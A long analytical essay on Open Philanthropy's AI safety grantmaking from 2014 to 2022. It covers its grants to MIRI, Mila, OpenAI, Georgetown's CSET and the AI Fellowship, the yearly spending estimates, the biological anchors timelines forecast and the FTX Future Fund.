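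Some technical advisers had reservations about Bengio's research plan, and Open Philanthropy intended to end its funding in 2020 if he spent at least half of the money on work it didn't find promising. LessWrong readers were more excited about Bengio himself than about his plan. In the discussion under *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one recalled that he had been rather dismissive of AI safety three years earlier, and another stressed his credibility among deep learning researchers.

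Open Philanthropy's list of grants under the institute's old name has no renewal on similar terms, but it includes a second, much smaller grant for research on whether AI systems could be conscious or matter morally. Open Philanthropy's *Mila AI Safety Research* records a later grant of $2 million over two years for safety work.

Open Philanthropy wasn't stingy with Bengio, but one could object that it asked him too narrow a question. A professor with a full laboratory may need only $400,000 a year, but with several million he might have recruited new colleagues to work on safety full-time. Open Philanthropy's account of the grant doesn't mention any offer to fund such hiring.

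### OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it saw fit, and having Karnofsky join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee the organisation's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership.

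Open Philanthropy started from the view that whoever built the most advanced AI would have the most influence over whether it was safe. Relying largely on its technical advisers, it judged that only OpenAI and DeepMind were clearly aiming for transformative AI, advancing the technology and employing top researchers. It thought a close relationship with one of them might lead to more safety work there, make the subject respectable elsewhere and create jobs for researchers who wanted to work on it. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week to argue for alignment research, where there was promising work to do, and for serious analysis of the policy problems AI might create.

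Open Philanthropy expected the size of its OpenAI grant to surprise readers and gave several reasons for it. It thought AI safety would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Since nobody could plan well ten years ahead, a close relationship with OpenAI seemed more useful than funding any particular line of research. OpenAI also had other large donors, so Open Philanthropy could give it a lot without becoming its main funder.

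Of its reservations, Open Philanthropy discussed the one about OpenAI's openness at greatest length. At its launch, OpenAI had emphasised distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might reduce the risks or might make misuse and accidents more likely. OpenAI had since moved closer to Open Philanthropy's view, but Open Philanthropy expected further disagreements. It did not discuss whether its money might speed up AI development, although Christiano had raised that danger in the conversation notes Open Philanthropy published in 2015.

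Open Philanthropy's relationships with OpenAI were also unusually close. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this, which let readers discount its judgement, but a $30 million grant arguably needed an independent assessment as well.

Hoffman (2017) soon criticized the OpenAI grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, writing that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money didn't mean much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement.

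Later critics have mainly argued that the grant sped up AI. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its functional expenses. That puts the total at around $32 million, so an extra $10 million a year was a large addition. AI research is unpredictable, and a laboratory with more money can afford more failed experiments before it needs a success to show investors. The endorsement may have mattered more than the money, because it could have encouraged people who cared about safety to take jobs at OpenAI, where some of them worked on making models more capable.

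The main defence of the 2017 grant to OpenAI is that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. It already existed, and its founders and backers had promised up to $1 billion. Without the grant, it might have sought outside investment before 2019, the year it created a for-profit arm, so the grant could have delayed its turn to commercial investors. There is no way to test this, and it doesn't address the concern about the people who went to work there.

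Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would otherwise have done similar work. He also said much of the point of the grant was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he did not count it among Open Philanthropy's worse grants.

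His defence is reasonable for the seat, but it fits less well with Open Philanthropy's 2017 statement that general support for OpenAI would be "likely beneficial on its own". Staff evidently thought giving OpenAI more money was good in itself, or at least not harmful.

Little is public about what Karnofsky persuaded OpenAI to do, so it is hard to judge how much the seat achieved. According to OpenAI, Musk had left the board by early 2018 and Karnofsky was one of four directors. Karnofsky left in 2021, after Dario and Daniela Amodei had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked for him at Open Philanthropy, became a director that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. Critics can fairly say that the influence Open Philanthropy had hoped for failed when it was most needed,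 though the grant had long ended by then.

The grant also makes it hard to say simply that Open Philanthropy gave too little. Its $10 million a year was more than the $7 million budget Russell had in mind for Berkeley, so money was available when Karnofsky thought a grantee would be important enough. A critic who counts the grant as AI safety spending has to admit that Open Philanthropy was willing to spend heavily as early as 2017. Excluding it because OpenAI mostly worked on making AI more capable changes the complaint to one about what Open Philanthropy funded. And if the grant did speed up AI, a larger budget controlled by the same people might have done more harm.

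### The AI Fellowship

The Open Phil AI Fellowship funded doctoral students in machine learning and brought them together once or twice a year. Open Philanthropy chose seven of more than 180 applicants for the first class, in 2018. It chose eight of more than 175 in 2019, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*. In 2020 it chose ten of more than 380. The fellowship cost roughly $235,000 per fellow over five years.

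Ryan Carey, who worked on AI risk, criticised the programme in May 2020 in the comments on Gertler's *Open Philanthropy: Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* (2020), a repost of the organisation's annual review. He thought the Fellowship gave a lot of weight to applicants' supervisors, universities and publications and very little to whether their work was relevant. In his own research, he had come across only a few of the fellows' papers. Better-informed people had told him that excellent researchers in unrelated areas tend to take such money without changing direction much. A member of the programme's staff, catherio, replied that the Fellowship was a community and a multi-year project. Carey answered that a community's value also depends on what its members want to study.

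The selection criteria partly support him. Open Philanthropy looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making AI's long-term effects a central focus of research. A student could meet the last criterion without having done any work on the subject. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) listed similar criteria that autumn.

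The fellows' own research descriptions are more mixed. Of the 25 people in the first three classes, about four described work that was plainly about alignment. Smitha Milli, for instance, studied how a system can learn what its users want when they don't behave rationally. Roughly ten more worked on making systems reliable or explaining what happens inside them, which could help with safety but was also ordinary machine learning research. The rest described work with little obvious connection to safety, including two projects that anyone worried about speeding up AI would hesitate to fund. Aidan Gomez was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), and Cody Coleman wanted to make state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce.

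Carey's charge fits the 2018 class best, since none of its seven members described their work as alignment. It fits the 2020 class less well, because that class included Dan Hendrycks, who was devising ways to measure how well a model's behaviour matches human values, and Ethan Perez, who wanted to train systems to answer questions that people can't answer themselves. Both became well-known safety researchers. But they were already working on these problems when Open Philanthropy chose them, so they aren't evidence that the Fellowship changed anyone's direction. A proper test would compare the fellows' later work with that of applicants who narrowly missed out.

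The Fellowship rejected more than 95% of applicants, and another ten places would have cost about $2.3 million. If many of the rejected applicants were promising, adding places was an easy way to spend more. It might not have added many researchers, though, since the Fellowship was for people who were doing doctorates anyway. In 2021 Open Philanthropy reduced the number of places, choosing only four fellows, and the cost fell to $1 million.

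### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The largest grant of these years went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which was to advise the American government on new technologies and their effects on security, starting with AI. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the intelligence community's research agency. Luke Muehlhauser, who had led MIRI in 2012 and now worked at Open Philanthropy, investigated the grant.

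Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the reasoning behind the grant. If AI kept advancing quickly, governments would face more pressure to act, and the details of their actions could matter a great deal. Open Philanthropy feared national security officials were too focused on staying technologically ahead of rivals, which could make accidents and arms races more likely. It thought Matheny had a unique combination of government experience and concern about these dangers. The sum was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. Even so, Open Philanthropy said it gave less each year to AI than to global health or scientific research.

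Open Philanthropy worried that useful advice might be impossible while the risks of advanced AI were so poorly understood, and that drawing officials' attention to the subject could lead to premature, harmful regulation. It also relied heavily on Matheny, and said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It gave the centre another $8 million in January 2021, and Matheny left for the White House that March. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a further $38.9 million from Open Philanthropy that August, so it apparently had confidence in the centre without him.

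This grant doesn't affect the argument that technical research was short of money, but it matters to the broader argument that AI safety as a whole was, because $11 million a year was ten times what Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley centre.

### The allied funds

Smaller donors might have supported people whom Open Philanthropy overlooked. For most of this period they didn't do much of it.

Nick Beckstead, who investigated the first two MIRI grants for Open Philanthropy, also ran the Long-Term Future Fund from its launch in 2017. By July 2018 the fund had more than $1 million unspent, and its only published grant was about $14,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the nonprofit that distributed some of Tallinn's money. Beckstead rarely seriously considered unsolicited proposals for small new projects unless someone he trusted strongly recommended them. He didn't have time to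 vet them, and he thought badly vetted projects could crowd out better ones. He suggested that applicants try EA Grants, a separate programme, but it was closed to the public at the time, so people with small projects and no well-placed supporter had few sources of funding.

Beckstead made his last grants that July, using up the money he controlled, and stepped down. In an explanation published by the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the fund, he said he was supposed to use the fund for grants he couldn't make through Open Philanthropy (CEA, 2018). He had found fewer of these than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's own budget in these areas had grown so quickly, and he thought his time was better spent at Open Philanthropy.

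But Beckstead also said that the main thing he had wanted to do at Open Philanthropy, and couldn't, was make larger grants for effective altruism and global catastrophic risks. This is some of the best evidence that funders spent too little, because it comes from one of the people making the grants and concerns work he already supported. He didn't explain what had stopped him, and global catastrophic risks include pandemics as well as AI. Still, he was describing a limit on how much money he could approve. Open Philanthropy's plan for 2019, which Gertler reposted with the later review, was to avoid major growth in its total giving for the time being.

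*Announcing new EA Funds management teams* introduced Matt Fallshaw, Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as Beckstead's successors, with Fallshaw as chair. They opened a month-long application round in early 2019. They reopened it for two more weeks after receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000, according to Long-Term Future Fund (2019). The open round gave people without well-placed supporters a way to apply, which Beckstead hadn't had the time to offer.

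The Survival and Flourishing Fund took over Tallinn's grantmaking that year, too late to make up for much of what Open Philanthropy had missed before 2020.

### What the reasons have in common

Open Philanthropy relied on a small circle of people to tell it whom to trust. The four advisers who assessed MIRI's papers included two OpenAI employees, and advisers' opinions also strongly influenced the grants to Mila and OpenAI. Toner went from Open Philanthropy to the founding team at Georgetown while also helping to run the Long-Term Future Fund. A circle this small could investigate only a limited number of grants, and its members were likely to overlook the same people. Hiring might have widened the circle, but Open Philanthropy, which had just over 40 staff, made hiring a fairly low priority in its plans for 2020.

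Open Philanthropy was also reluctant to supply too much of any one organisation's budget. From 2017 onwards, it aimed to provide about half of MIRI's. A funder that provides at most half can give no more than all the other donors combined, which is a tight limit in a field with so few donors. Open Philanthropy made exceptions for new centres, but they needed a leader with the standing of Russell or Matheny.

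Concern for academic credibility affected who received grants and how much they received. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, close to what it expected to give its stronger academic grantees, and worried that MIRI's reputation would put other researchers off. Respected professors were worth involving because students and colleagues would follow them. But established researchers already had work they cared about, and only some would change it for a grant.

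Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that in much of its AI work it prioritized building a field that could respond to many possible futures over supporting any particular line of research. That made sense for a funder that didn't know what advanced AI would look like or when it would arrive, but it meant paying for students and new centres, which take years to produce results.

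## How much was spent between 2014 and 2020

Open Philanthropy committed at least $115 million to AI safety between 2015 and 2020. Most of it went to OpenAI and the Georgetown think tank, and about $24 million went to technical research elsewhere. The yearly figures depend heavily on whether one counts money in the year the funder announces a grant or the year the grantee spends it.

### The yearly figures

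Totals for the whole field come from combining estimates made by different methods. The main source for 2014–2017 is the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which estimates spending for 2014–2016 and forecasts it for 2017. The figure of about $40 million for 2019 comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people in the effective altruism movement. For 2020, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* quotes a range of $10–50 million from *The Precipice*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord on threats to humanity's survival.

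The two Open Philanthropy columns in the table total its main AI grants: its share of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, the Berkeley centre, Mila, OpenAI, Georgetown, four grants to MIRI and the first three classes of the AI Fellowship. They leave out smaller grants, so every figure is a minimum. The first of these columns enters each grant in full on its award date, as the funders do. Good Ventures, for instance, lists the whole $30 million for OpenAI under March 2017. The last column spreads the OpenAI grant evenly over three years, as in Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support*, and the Georgetown grant over five.

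| Year | Whole field ($ million) | Open Philanthropy, by year announced ($ million) | Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Georgetown spread ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | 3.28 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2016 | 6.56 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 2017 | 10.5 (forecast) | 36.2 | 16.2 |
| 2018 | no estimate | 1.2 | 11.2 |
| 2019 | about 40 (2017–2019 average) | 60.0 | 26.0 |
| 2020 | 10–50 | 10.0 | 21.0 |
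| 2015–2020 | | 115 | 82 |

In 2014 nearly all the work took place at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, and spending had nearly quadrupled. The Centre for Effective Altruism included only work explicitly meant to prevent catastrophe from superintelligent machines, and tried to assign money to the year in which the work happened. It assumed that the winners of the Future of Life Institute's $7 million grant competition spent none of the money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. If it had counted the $7 million when the institute awarded it, the total for 2015 would have been about $10 million instead of $3.28 million.

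Some of the growth in spending came from higher pay. Several researchers moved from MIRI and the Oxford institute to DeepMind and OpenAI, where the estimate is based on a cost of about $300,000 a year per researcher, including computing. Someone who left a thinly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could add ten times as much to the field's measured spending without a matching increase in research.

The forecast for 2017 dates from that February, a month before the OpenAI grant. The Centre for Effective Altruism called it a very loose guess and left out Bengio's group in Montreal. (*An Overview* repeats it as about $9 million, though the original has $10.5 million.)

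80,000 Hours based its $40 million figure for 2019 on Open Philanthropy's average annual grants over 2017–2019, because multi-year grants make single years misleading. It then made minor adjustments and added a guess for other donors. The OpenAI and Georgetown grants both fall within those years and average about $28 million a year, roughly 70% of the field's apparent budget. Everything else, including other donors' gifts, came to about $12 million a year.

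With that average for each year from 2017 to 2019, the estimates add up to about $140–180 million for the whole field over the seven years. The total is rough because it mixes money committed with money spent, and the estimates don't cover the same organisations.

### What the counting rule changes

By year of announcement, Open Philanthropy's main AI grants fell from $36 million in 2017 to $1 million in 2018, rose to $60 million in 2019, and fell again to $10 million in 2020. Depending on the year chosen, these totals could be used to argue that the funder had lost interest or that it was spending lavishly.

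OpenAI, Berkeley, Montreal and MIRI were all still receiving money in 2018. Spreading only the two largest grants over the years they covered reduces the fall in spending between 2017 and 2018 to about $5 million. Spreading the smaller multi-year grants as well makes the two years almost equal, at about $13 million each.

Committed money better measures what a donor was willing to do, since Open Philanthropy decided in January 2019 to give Georgetown $55 million and had little reason to revisit that decision each year. What grantees had spent by the time GPT-3 appeared is more relevant to the argument that alignment research was behind at that point. Georgetown was due only $22 million of its grant by the end of 2020, and the last column of the table has a lower total because it excludes the other $33 million.

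Even the figures that spread grants over time may date the spending too early, because new centres have to hire before they can spend. The Centre for Effective Altruism warned in 2017 that slow hiring at the new academic centres would limit the field's spending.

The $115 million can be checked against an independent count, *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, which analysed 107 grants that the funder's website filed under AI. After adjusting for inflation, annual commitments rose by an average of about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021. But the totals varied so much from year to year that a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in nine if there were no real growth.

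The analysis extended its trend line to predict $105 million for 2025. Working backwards along the same line gives an average of about $31 million a year for 2015–2021, or $216 million in all. At least $60 million of that was granted in 2021, when Open Philanthropy renewed its support for Berkeley and Georgetown. That leaves no more than about $156 million for 2015–2020, so the main grants probably make up most of the true total. They are nearly complete for the early years. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* put the funder's AI giving at around $7.5 million by September 2016, and the main grants up to then come to $7.3 million.

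How grants are labeled can distort the spending total as much as how they are dated. Open Philanthropy committed about $12.25 million to the Future of Humanity Institute for work on AI, biosecurity and broader research on humanity's future, according to a grant description reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The table omits this award because only part of it was for AI. Counting it all under 2018 would raise that year's figure from $1.2 million to more than $13 million. In a smaller example, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists the yearly grants to that institute from 2017 to 2020, totaling $626,000, under global catastrophic risks.

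The grants database has caused worse mistakes. The analyst behind the independent count downloaded it and found only three grants labelled as AI, although the website listed more than a hundred. *Historical EA funding data (2022)* attributes a similar problem to the download keeping only one label per grant, so that a grant tagged with both "Longtermism" and AI appeared only under "Longtermism". In the discussion below it, a reader concluded that in 2022 another donor had given ten times as much to AI as Open Philanthropy had. The author replied that a single mislabelled grant was worth over $13 million.

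### Technical research, governance and field-building

When the funders later admitted to having been slow, they were talking about technical research. The main grants of 2015–2020 divide roughly like this:

| Main purpose | Grants | Committed ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 2015 competition, Berkeley, MIRI, Mila | 24 | 21% |
| Field-building | AI Fellowship | 6 | 5% |
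| Governance | Georgetown | 55 | 48% |
| General support for a developer | OpenAI | 30 | 26% |

The categories of technical research, governance and field-building overlap. Some winners of the 2015 competition studied economics or autonomous weapons, the Berkeley centre trained students, and most of the fellows did technical research of some kind. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists scholarships and career advice under governance, though they could equally be called field-building. It also lists grants that were only partly meant to improve governance, so adding its list to a list of technical grants could count some money twice.

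The $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, at $10 million a year, is the hardest spending to classify. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, just before the funding began. At $300,000 each, they would have cost at most $450,000 a year. The safety team grew afterwards, but counting the full $30 million as technical safety research would more than double the total for that category, mostly by including work on making AI more capable.

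Excluding OpenAI, the main technical grants hardly grew. The grants announced each year totaled $6.1 million in 2016, $6.2 million in 2017, nothing in 2018, $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. Spread over the years they covered, they provided about $3 million a year in 2017 and 2018 and a little over $4 million in 2019. These are small sums for a cause that Karnofsky had made a major priority, and they support the claim that funders spent too little better than the total for AI safety does.

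Including smaller grants would raise these totals. If 80,000 Hours' average is right, all AI safety donors committed about $120 million from 2017 to 2019, of which Open Philanthropy's main grants account for $97 million. Even if the other $23 million all went to technical research, the technical total outside OpenAI would have averaged only about $10.5 million a year.

Technical and non-technical work received roughly equal sums in 2014, but by 2016 technical research took about 70% of the field's spending. The Centre for Effective Altruism warned that non-technical funding was falling behind, which might leave officials without guidance and research teams without good ways to communicate. It suggested a doctoral or master's programme to train people in AI policy, but it also wanted more academics who could lead technical projects. A funder who read this warning in 2017 had some reason to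 put a large grant into governance, as Open Philanthropy did in 2019.

### Compared with total giving

According to 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*, Open Philanthropy's grants across all causes grew from about $30 million a year in 2014–2015 to $200–300 million by 2017. The organisation then chose to hold its giving steady for several years while it evaluated its work and built up its staff. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* (2019) reports well over $100 million in grants for 2018, and his *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* and *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* report over $200 million each for 2019 and 2020.

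Shares for single years are nearly useless because they vary so much. The main AI grants were about 1% of Open Philanthropy's total giving in 2018 and perhaps 30% in 2019. Over 2017–2019 they averaged $32 million a year, or roughly 12% of total annual giving of about $260 million. *An Overview* calculates the same percentage for everything Open Philanthropy had given since 2017, so the share in the early years was not unusually low by the funder's own later standard.

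This comparison shows which causes the funder preferred when they competed for a limited budget. 80,000 Hours estimated that AI received $40 million a year across the effective altruism movement, about the same as biosecurity and less than the $55 million for farm animal welfare. Global health received $185 million, but much of that came from GiveWell's other donors, who would not have supported AI.

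People close to the funders thought AI's share was too low. In a 2020 survey of attendees at a meeting of the movement's leaders, respondents wanted 28% of its combined money and labour to go to AI, while 80,000 Hours put the actual share at 13%. Many respondents worked for longtermist organisations, which may explain part of the gap, and the movement could have closed it by adding people as well as money. Still, the survey shows that the view that too little was spent on AI predates ChatGPT.

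80,000 Hours suggested an innocent explanation for the imbalance: global health already had charities that could absorb large donations, while funders of AI and other newer causes were still working out what to support. We can't tell from the comparison with total giving whether that was true, or whether the total itself was high enough, since a donor could give half of a very small budget to AI.

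### Compared with wealth

According to 80,000 Hours, Forbes estimated Moskovitz's fortune at $8 billion in 2015. The main AI grants averaged 0.4% of that amount per year from 2017 to 2019 and totaled 1.4% of it from 2015 to 2020.

The fortune was 2.6 times as large by 2021, but judging the early grants against that figure would be unfair, because much of the growth in the movement's funds came in 2020 and 2021. Much of the fortune was also in shares of Facebook and Asana rather than cash. Selling a large stake quickly can push the price down, but this was hardly an obstacle to grants of less than half a percent of the fortune a year.

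At a leaders' meeting in 2020, the median respondent thought the movement should donate 3% of its capital each year. Three percent of $8 billion is $240 million, close to what Open Philanthropy was already giving. If 28% of that had gone to AI, the share the leaders preferred, AI would have received roughly $67 million a year, about twice what the main grants provided.

Comparing spending with the donors' wealth shows that they could have afforded to spend more, but not whether there were good projects to fund. It also makes saving to give later look like refusing to give. Moskovitz and Tuna have said they want to give away everything within their lifetimes, and 80,000 Hours thought this would soon require about $1 billion a year. A dollar that grew with Moskovitz's fortune from 2015 would have become $2.60 by 2021, so waiting increased what they could eventually give.

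### Compared with the AI industry

*Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* estimates that people spent about $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, and billions on making AI more capable. The $50 million figure is the top of Ord's range. If "billions" means at least $2 billion, people spent at least 40 times as much on making AI more capable as on reducing its worst risks.

A ratio like that shows that the world neglected the problem, but it is weak evidence that any particular donor spent too little. If Open Philanthropy had tripled its grants, the AI industry would still have spent many times more than the safety field. The ratio also doesn't measure how much safety research was needed. Developers spend much of their money on computing power to train ever larger models, and research on alignment theory needs very little computing power.

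In 2017, OpenAI's expenses were around $32 million, while Open Philanthropy's main AI grants came to $36 million, most of it for OpenAI itself. For about 0.4% of Moskovitz's fortune a year, the donors could in principle have funded a safety laboratory with the same budget as one of the leading AI developers, though they would have needed someone to lead it and enough good researchers to staff it. By 2020 the leading developers were spending so much that matching them would have been much harder.

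### What the figures leave out

The estimates treat company safety teams inconsistently. The Centre for Effective Altruism included them up to 2017. It thought DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, and the teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together would have cost roughly $1–2 million a year. 80,000 Hours counted only donations, so part of the later growth in these teams is missing. *An Overview* also leaves company teams out of its main chart, but separately estimates that four companies were spending about $32 million a year on safety by the mid-2020s. It multiplies the size of each team by a typical salary and doubles the result to cover other costs.

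Private gifts are even harder to trace. 80,000 Hours guessed that donors other than Open Philanthropy gave about $30 million a year to longtermist causes and to building the effective altruism movement, and divided this among causes based on its impressions. It called the guess especially uncertain. The error for Tallinn is probably smaller than his later reputation suggests, because his giving rose to $15–20 million a year only in 2021, when the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum soared (Timelines Wiki).

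Open Philanthropy's records are incomplete too. *Historical EA funding data (2025)* corrected its recent totals for grants that the funder had not yet published or never would. In the discussion, one reader suggested the database might be missing as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. Most of the delayed grants from 2015–2020 should have appeared by now, but any that the funder chose not to publish are still missing.

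The totals leave out unpaid and underpaid work. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 430 highly committed members of the movement worked on AI in 2019. Valuing each person's labour at $100,000 a year, it put their contribution at $43 million, slightly more than all the donations. By the same method, biosecurity and farm animal welfare had far more money than labour. This suggests that AI was better supplied with people than those causes were, which weakens the argument that a shortage of people kept the grants small. But the valuation could be wrong by a factor of ten, and the survey behind it didn't show how many of the 430 could lead a research group.

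Universities are the largest unknown. *An Overview* estimated that academic research not funded by these donors contributes between $220,000 and $64 million a year to AI safety. The figure depends on whether one includes work on subjects such as reliability and transparency by researchers who weren't trying to prevent a catastrophe.

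## 2020–2022: GPT-3, new forecasts and the question of when to spend

GPT-3 worked in much the same way as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before, but it was more than a hundred times as large. The extra size made it surprisingly capable. A user could describe a task, add a few examples, and often get a decent result without training the model further. In 2016 Karnofsky had thought that transformative AI might need one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning. GPT-3 was evidence that developers could get at least part of the way there by buying more computing power.

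If that was right, the funders might have less time than they had assumed, and the money they were saving might arrive too late to help.

### The biological anchors forecast

Open Philanthropy had begun its own forecast before GPT-3 appeared. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, worked on it mainly between May 2019 and July 2020.

Cotra started from the amount of computation needed to train an AI system. Training GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 arithmetic operations. Nobody knew how many a transformative system would take, so she looked to biology for guesses, which she called anchors. One low guess was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. A very high one was all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed during evolution. For the guesses in between, she imagined a neural network about as powerful as a brain and varied whether it would have to work at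 a task for seconds, hours or years before getting feedback. Longer tasks increase the computation needed for training because the system must run for longer to get each piece of feedback.

She spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the chance that all of them were much too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. She then projected how much computation the largest training run could use each year, based on how much developers would pay, how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how quickly researchers would find more efficient methods. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she explained that she used the date when training would become affordable as a proxy for when transformative AI would arrive.

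*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the result as roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050, which was close to Cotra's overall view in 2020. But she warned when she posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong in September 2020 that the estimates were very much in flux and that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". The estimates also depended heavily on judgement. One forecaster recalls changing her inputs to the values he thought most likely and getting a median of around 2030.

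The median now looks about twenty years too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributes most of the error to Cotra underestimating how quickly researchers would find more efficient methods. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because nobody could yet measure progress towards it directly. She estimated about 30% a year, but the actual rate for leading models has been about 200%.

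Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for how efficiently developers use it) grew about 10.7-fold a year, rather than the roughly 3.6-fold she had expected. Alexander puts the gap her forecast had to cover at about twelve powers of ten, which would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and about 12 at 10.7-fold. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model, so a careful reader in 2020 could have found the weak point, though not the correct figure.

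Karnofsky published his own forecast in 2021, giving transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Yudkowsky attacks these forecasts in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. In a comment under the post, Karnofsky says they broadly represent what he had believed for several years. He adds that he could sympathise with someone who said 40–50% by 2036, but not with someone who said less than 10%.

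The minimum he gave for 2036 was the same as in 2016. Five years of progress, including GPT-3, had not led him to raise it, although his actual estimate could have been higher. Cotra changed her mind faster. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) records that she moved her median from 2050 to 2040, close to the 2041 that forecasters on the website Metaculus then gave for artificial general intelligence. Her probability for AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. One reason was that she now thought AI would only have to automate most AI research, because that would speed up everything else.

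### New grants and the FTX Future Fund

Spending rose before Cotra revised her forecast. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) puts Open Philanthropy's AI risk spending at $80 million in 2021, compared with about $10 million in main grants the year before. Roughly three-quarters of the 2021 total went to the Georgetown and Berkeley renewals. The rest included money for a kind of technical group that had barely existed in 2016.

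Redwood Research, a new nonprofit in Berkeley, ran alignment experiments on language models. Open Philanthropy gave it about $9.4 million in 2021 and another $10.7 million in 2022. In an early project, Redwood tried to train a model to continue stories without ever describing an injury, while people searched for prompts that would make it fail. The stories were a harmless stand-in for situations where a single failure would be disastrous. Donors could not have funded this project in 2016, because no language model could yet write a passable story.

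Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which at first worked mostly on theory. Among other problems, it studied how to get an AI system to report what it has learned when people can't check the answer. Open Philanthropy gave the centre $265,000 in early 2022. Such work needs little equipment, and a donor could have paid for more of it years earlier if enough people had been able to do it.

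For most of 2022, longtermists seemed to have a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried had made a fortune from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and that February his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to support longtermist projects. The fund aimed to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Beckstead ran it, after being unable to make the larger grants he wanted at Open Philanthropy. The fund took open applications and also gave more than a hundred people budgets to grant as they saw fit, which avoided the shortage of grantmakers that had limited Open Philanthropy.

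By October the fund had granted about $31 million for work on AI risk, according to Cook and Corlouer. That was more than the total of Open Philanthropy's main grants for technical research outside OpenAI from 2015 to 2020. This suggests that donors could give money much faster than they had before 2020, but the fund did not last long enough for anyone to judge how good its grants were. Donors also had more to fund in 2022 than in 2017, because the field had more researchers and better models.

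FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, after customers discovered that it could not return their deposits. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before. Some grantees never received money they had been counting on, and others worried that creditors would demand repayment of money they had already spent. The Alignment Research Center said it would return $1.25 million because the money belonged to FTX's customers. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Longtermist causes lost several hundred million dollars a year in expected funding, and Open Philanthropy was once again by far the largest donor.

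### The case for waiting

Karnofsky was thinking about when to give well before he advised on Good Ventures' fortune. In GiveWell's *Give now or give later?* (2011), he saw no clear answer and preferred to give a fixed percentage of his own income each year. One reason to wait is that investments grow. Christiano offered another in *The best reason to give later*. He argued that people had rigorously assessed only a very small fraction of the possible ways to do good, so there was a very good chance that they would soon be able to identify better ones than the best they knew of.

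Open Philanthropy's policy drew on both reasons. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) set a ceiling of 5% of the donors' available capital per year while the staff were still learning and hiring. Five percent is the minimum American private foundations must pay out, and it was roughly what Tuna and Moskovitz could expect to earn after inflation, so their capital would stay about the same. The percentage was to rise later.

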